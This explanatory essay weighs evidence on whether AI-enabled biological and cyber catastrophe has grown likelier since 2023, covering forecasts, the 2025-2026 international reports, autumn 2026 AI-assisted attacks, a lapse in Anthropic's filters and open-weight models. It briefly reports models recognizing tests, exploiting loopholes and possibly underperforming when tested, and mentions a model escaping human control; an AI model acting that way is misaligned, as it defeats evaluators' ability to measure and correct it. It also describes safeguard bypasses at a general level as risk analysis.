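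A few weeks may be enough for a company to strengthen safeguards it has already built, but it is very little time for a hospital to replace old software or for a government to require DNA suppliers to screen their orders. Outsiders who want to prepare have to rely on longer-range forecasts, which have been much less accurate.

### The international reports of 2025 and 2026

The governments at Bletchley commissioned a regular scientific review of AI risks, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition came out in January 2025. The second followed in February 2026 and covered evidence published before December 2025.

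In the later edition, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Several developers had added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices make weapons. Models had also become more likely to recognize tests and exploit loopholes in them. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary comparing the two editions, described "a fundamental shift" in AI's relationship with biological research.

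The second edition's description of what AI could do in cyberattacks quickly went out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks and lacked the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption. Two months after publication, Mythos Preview completed a long, multi-stage attack in a simulation. By July, the same model had helped find the weakness in HAWK, which is a method for signing data rather than encrypting it.

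Bengio and colleagues thought controlled studies and new benchmarks suggested that AI could help people develop biological weapons substantially more than the internet alone could, but that larger studies were needed to confirm this. Active Site published a much larger trial the same month and found that AI gave novices no significant benefit.

The second edition also projected that models could finish programming projects of several hours by 2027 or 2028, and of several days by 2030, if the length of task they complete 80 per cent of the time kept doubling every seven months. At that rate, a length of half an hour would grow to about 1.6 hours in a year. METR's 50 per cent time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, and if the 80 per cent length grew that fast, it would reach four hours in the same period. The projected dates have not yet arrived, but models could reach these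 lengths sooner than projected.

### Test scores compared with real harm

Forecasters have made their clearest errors about test scores, where they have mostly underestimated progress. The virology forecasts are the best example. The UK AI Security Institute's projection for cyber time horizons also proved too slow, even after the institute revised it.

The best-tested forecasts of what people can do with a model were too high. Specialists overestimated how many novices could do laboratory work with a model's help, after underestimating how soon a model would answer questions as well as a virologist. Both errors would make sense if models' test scores rise quickly but the practical skill people gain from using them rises slowly. However, the evidence on practical skill comes mainly from one trial of mid-2025 models.

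Forecasts of actual harm have hardly been tested. Suppose one person puts the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3 per cent and another puts it at 1.5 per cent. If no epidemic happens, that will barely favor the first forecast, because both people thought one was very unlikely. At those yearly rates, such epidemics would happen on average about once in 330 years or once in 67, so it could take many decades to learn which forecaster was closer.

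Cyberattacks are frequent enough that forecasts about them can be checked sooner, and the British forecasts of 2023 did fairly well. But they were broad predictions that the speed and scale of attacks would increase, and officials didn't say by how much. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a rise in recorded attacks could reflect better detection. On the available record, forecasters have been more wrong about scores than about harm, partly because their forecasts of harm were much harder to get wrong.

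### Forecasts for thresholds not yet crossed

Few forecasts about the design of new biological weapons or about loss of control give both dates and probabilities. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drew up four scenarios for AI in 2030, which Bengio and colleagues included in their report. They range from progress stalling soon after 2025 to AI matching or exceeding people at cognitive work. Progress in 2026 has ruled out an immediate stall, but not a later one. The OECD considered all four scenarios plausible and assigned them no probabilities, so they are useful for planning but can't be scored like forecasts.

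For known biological weapons, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what a repeat of the laboratory trial would find. After seeing the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected 7 per cent of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. One trial of the same size could not reliably distinguish between these rates, because with 77 people in the AI group, the observed rate could easily be three points above or below a true rate of 7 per cent by chance.

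The forecasters thought a much larger effect would raise the risk of an outbreak. If 25 per cent succeeded in the laboratory with AI and only 5 per cent without it, their median estimate of the 2028 risk would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. The risk would only roughly double despite the fivefold gain in success, presumably because an attacker would still face other obstacles.

In a pilot study on AI research, forecasters estimated the probability that the next few years would include a two-year period with as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would be three times the earlier pace, between the doubling in Anthropic's threshold and the fivefold speed-up that OpenAI lists as a sign of its Critical threshold. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20 per cent and superforecasters 8 per cent. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18 per cent if AI outperformed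 human researchers on month-long projects, so they thought even this ability would probably not triple the pace.

The superforecasters predicted the laboratory trial better, but that is a weak reason to prefer their lower figure of 8 per cent. They also wrongly expected models to take until about 2030 to match the virologists, and if they have made a similar mistake about research ability, their figure is too low.

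## The argument that the gap has narrowed, and the objections to it

Since 2023, models' test scores have risen faster than forecasters expected, while the help novices get from models in a laboratory has fallen short of forecasts. Whether the world has moved closer to a catastrophe therefore depends on how the scores connect to real harm. The argument that it has moved closer rests on four premises:

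1. Models do better on tests tied to dangerous tasks.
2. Those tests track abilities that matter in the world.
3. The remaining obstacles for an attacker are few or shrinking.
4. Safeguards do not fully cancel the gain.

If all four are true, less stands between a frontier model and a catastrophe than in 2023. This is a claim about change, so it could be right even if a catastrophe is still very unlikely.

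Some people inside the AI companies hold a more alarming version of this view. Associated Press (2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving AI. Coxon wrote that some colleagues believed AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade. A model that escaped human control could do harm without an outside attacker, so the obstacles that attackers face offer little reassurance about that danger.

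Outside the companies, the essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* presents biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Its title is a reply to the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the best-known opponents of the argument that the gap has narrowed. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that society can handle AI's dangers much as it has handled those of other technologies, mainly by becoming more resilient. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits.

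Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. The median outcome could be free of catastrophe whether the chance of one is 1 per cent or 20 per cent. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how much attention unlikely disasters deserve.

### From test scores to real ability

The improvement in scores is hard to dispute. Memorized answers and changes in the tests explain some of it, but Astra did far better than its predecessor even on software flaws disclosed after its training data ended. The best models also beat virologists on exams by a wide margin, though some releases, such as Astra, brought no general improvement in biological knowledge.

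There is more doubt about whether the scores track abilities that matter. Narayanan argues, in slides that share the essay's title, that the gap between models and products is big and that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. The same objection applies to weapons, since models that did well on virology exams gave novices little measurable help in the Active Site trial.

More realistic tests could answer the objection, but few exist. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) rates Anthropic's trials with experts as the most relevant biological evidence but notes that the trials are not standardized. Models might also underperform in such a trial if they detect that they are being tested.

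The objection is much weaker for cyberattacks, because a model can carry out the attack itself. Models broke into real companies during tests in 2026, and by that autumn, criminals were using AI agents against real targets.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that on November 3 British officials were warning of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months, but that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of software flaws coming to light. Just three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

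Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally designed for testing an organization's defenses. They ran it on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. The UK agency said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, that the attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. It still called the result "an uplift in capability" because the frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run.

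American agencies described a similar pattern. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice from December 5, reports campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement. One framework, Artex, helped attackers at several stages, from scouting a target to stealing its data. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) points out that the FBI named no victims or culprits. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, but gave no count.

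Japan has published the most useful numbers. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, according to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com Staff, 2026), up from fewer than 200 a month from April through June. *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (Xinhua, 2026) gives 303 reports for all of September. The daily rate therefore rose about fivefold, from about 10 in September to 52 in early October.

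It is not clear how much of that increase came from AI. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches "are thought" to have involved it. One attack on a cloud provider can also lead many of its customers to file reports, so the number of breaches may have grown faster than the number of attacks. If attackers adopted a new framework in October, the increase may be due more to better software built around existing models than to better models.

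These attacks are good evidence that AI agents help real criminals, but weaker evidence that catastrophe is near, because the agencies mostly described intrusions and stolen data, which fall far short of what OpenAI counts as severe harm. The attacks' lack of novelty is only partly reassuring, because an attacker who can search a million systems for a forgotten password doesn't need to discover a new kind of flaw.

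The attackers also relied on known weaknesses in poorly defended systems, which OpenAI's Critical threshold does not cover. A model well below Critical can therefore contribute to a large rise in ordinary crime. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) similarly concludes from misuse of Claude that the risk lies less in new exploits than in helping attackers with few resources work faster and attack more targets.

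### Materials, skill and intent

Better AI tools matter less if other obstacles still stop an attacker. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may lower some information barriers to a biological attack, but argue that the attacker would still have to obtain materials, use specialized equipment and apply tacit know-how. Governments can strengthen those obstacles without restricting AI, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials.

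Other researchers have also questioned how much language models contribute by themselves. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) calls the size of their contribution "debated" and finds clearer risks where people combine the models with specialized biological tools. It found no credible claims as of August 2025 that models were suggesting previously unknown routes to a biological weapon.

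Intent also limits the risk. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals, though highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Better models don't change the fact that most people who could use one to plan mass murder have no wish to do so.

A model can raise the danger without removing every obstacle. Suppose an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of getting the necessary knowledge, a 10 per cent chance of getting the materials, a 30 per cent chance of doing the laboratory work and a 50 per cent chance of avoiding detection. If each figure assumes success at the earlier steps, the overall chance is 0.3 per cent. A model that raises the first figure to 80 per cent and changes nothing else raises the overall chance to 1.2 per cent.

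In this example, the skeptics are right that the attacker will almost certainly fail, but the danger has still quadrupled, as their opponents argue. The skeptics' case is stronger if few attackers were held back by a lack of knowledge, and weaker if models also help with the remaining steps, such as getting past DNA screening.

Lack of skill is now less of an obstacle to cybercrime. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related misuse since March 2025, and concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they coordinate AI tools, not in technical skill. The study covers only people Anthropic caught, so it may underrepresent the most skilled attackers.

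Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker, unlike a company, doesn't have to reorganize before using a new tool, so they don't rely on slow adoption to dismiss such attacks. Their case depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the tool. For years, freely available programs have found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders benefited because they could run these programs on their own systems first. They think language models may continue this pattern, though they expect a rough transition in which schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

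Defenders do not always act first. Software projects often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, and in the meantime an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw and exploit it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Martin reported that David Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on.

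The normal-technology view is therefore more convincing as a plan than as a description of the present. Its own proponents say that governments have done far too little to build resilience, and that they had yet to see concrete action at the federal level in the United States. DNA screening and better-defended hospitals could keep a catastrophe distant, but only once they are in place.

### Safeguards and the filter gap

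Hardly anyone claims that safeguards remove all the danger a model adds, so the important question is how much remains. Suppose unrestricted use of a frontier model makes an attacker four times as likely to succeed, as in the example above, and safeguards stop nine in ten attackers from getting this help.

| Situation | Average chance of success, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | 4 times |
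| Safeguards stop nine in ten, who then have no other model | 1.3 times |
| Safeguards stop nine in ten, who then use an open model that doubles their chances | 2.2 times |

Good safeguards remove most of the added danger in the second case but are much less valuable in the third, because the people they stop can go elsewhere.

Models have become harder to trick, and Astra refused far more of OpenAI's deceptive cyberattack prompts than Sol did. But an attacker needs only one prompt that works, and can reuse it until the developer notices. Anthropic expects its protections against help with known weapons to remain adequate, but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

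Safeguards can also fail without anyone bypassing them. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological filters had not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The failure lasted from May 2025, when the company first introduced these safeguards, until April 2026. The Next Web reported that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

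A setting meant only for internal use caused the problem by switching off both the filters and the records that would have revealed it. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of them could not have screened out even the attackers described in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have gotten a job testing its models.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to elicit harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 chosen at random from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses.

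This is fairly good evidence that nobody openly used the gap to plan an attack. It is weaker evidence that nobody broke a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions, because staff read only the conversations that a model had flagged. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. It still raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and said that other problems of this kind were now more likely to exist.

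In a separate failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get unauthorized access to several models. These included a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was available to them without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

A test of how well the filters resist trickery would have missed both failures, because it measures only filters that are running. Better refusal scores support the view that safeguards are improving, but they are little help in estimating how often a company forgets to apply them. The filter gap lasted nearly a year at a company that had made biological safeguards a priority, so other developers may well have gaps they have not found.

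### Open-weight models

Users of an open-weight model can remove its refusal training, and nobody can switch its filters back on once they are off. Users didn't need to remove the refusal training from GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the cyberattack or sensitive biology tasks it received.

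The remaining protection is the time open models take to catch up. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open model for cyberattack, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the lag at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the estimates don't show that the lag grew again after the summer.

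The gap in ability between open and frontier models can widen even as the lag in months shrinks. In 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. At that rate, an eight-month lag meant that open models could complete tasks about half as long as frontier models could. At the later estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, a lag of six and a half months means that they can complete tasks less than two-fifths as long.

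This explains how CAISI, the US government's testing body, could judge that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyberattacks when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. A half-year delay is also useful if defenders use it to fix their software, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview, so restricting the best closed models may matter more than *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) claims.

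If the lag stays at six to seven months, an open model would match Astra's hacking ability around March 2027. AISI warns that its results can't be used to predict whether open models will reproduce the unusually large jumps of 2026, so the wait could be longer. Cost is unlikely to be a barrier once such a model arrives. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's estimates of the lag cover only cyberattacks and may not apply to biology.

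### The absence of a mass-casualty attack

No AI-enabled attack is known to have caused mass casualties. Since millions of people have had access to capable models, this is evidence that access alone is not enough to carry out such an attack. It is much weaker evidence about whether the danger has grown.

In May 2025, about a year and a half ago, developers first said they could not rule out that their models would give dangerous help with biological weapons. If AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks happened at random twice a year on average, the chance of seeing none in that time would be only about 5 per cent. If they happened once a decade, it would be about 86 per cent. The absence of attacks so far therefore makes a rate of several a year implausible, but it is almost no evidence against a rate of one a decade, which would still be a dramatic change.

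The absence may mean that models don't help enough, that safeguards have stopped the people who tried, that hardly anyone has tried, or that an attack takes longer to prepare than the newest models have existed. If safeguards are the reason, the danger will grow as open models improve, while a lack of willing attackers would offer more lasting protection.

Failed attempts would help distinguish between them. Arrests, suspicious DNA orders and blocked accounts are more common than successful attacks, so a rise in them could give warning without a disaster. Cyberattacks already provide this kind of evidence, which is one reason the case for increased danger is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology.

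### Absolute and added risk

Developers and their critics sometimes disagree because they are measuring different risks. Absolute risk is the total chance of a catastrophe, while added risk is how much one more model adds to that chance, given what is already available. The argument that catastrophe is closer than in 2023 concerns absolute risk, so a company can't refute it by showing that its latest release adds little risk.

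Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 per cent without capable models, and the first such model raises it to 0.5 per cent. Nine rivals then release similar models, each adding 0.01 percentage points. Every rival can truthfully say that its release made almost no difference, but the total is now 0.59 per cent, nearly six times the original figure. Withdrawing any one of the ten models, including the first, would hardly reduce the risk.

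The company with the most capable model is least able to argue that releasing it adds little risk, because attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic was in this situation with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Strong safeguards can reduce the risk such a release adds, so a weaker open model that refuses nothing may add more risk than a stronger closed one.

Mowshowitz welcomed the assessment of both absolute and added risk in Anthropic's August report, but thought it odd that cyberattack was not among its main threats. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that two of the report's four risk ratings had gone up, though neither was above "low". Those ratings cover only Anthropic's models. The chance of a catastrophe involving at least one company's models is at least as high as the chance for the riskiest company alone, and could be considerably higher.

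No developer can lower that total much by acting alone. Anthropic has therefore made some commitments that apply only when it is confident that other leading developers are taking the same precautions. Such commitments could reduce absolute risk if several companies made them and could verify one another's conduct. Until then, each company can wait for the others to take precautions first.
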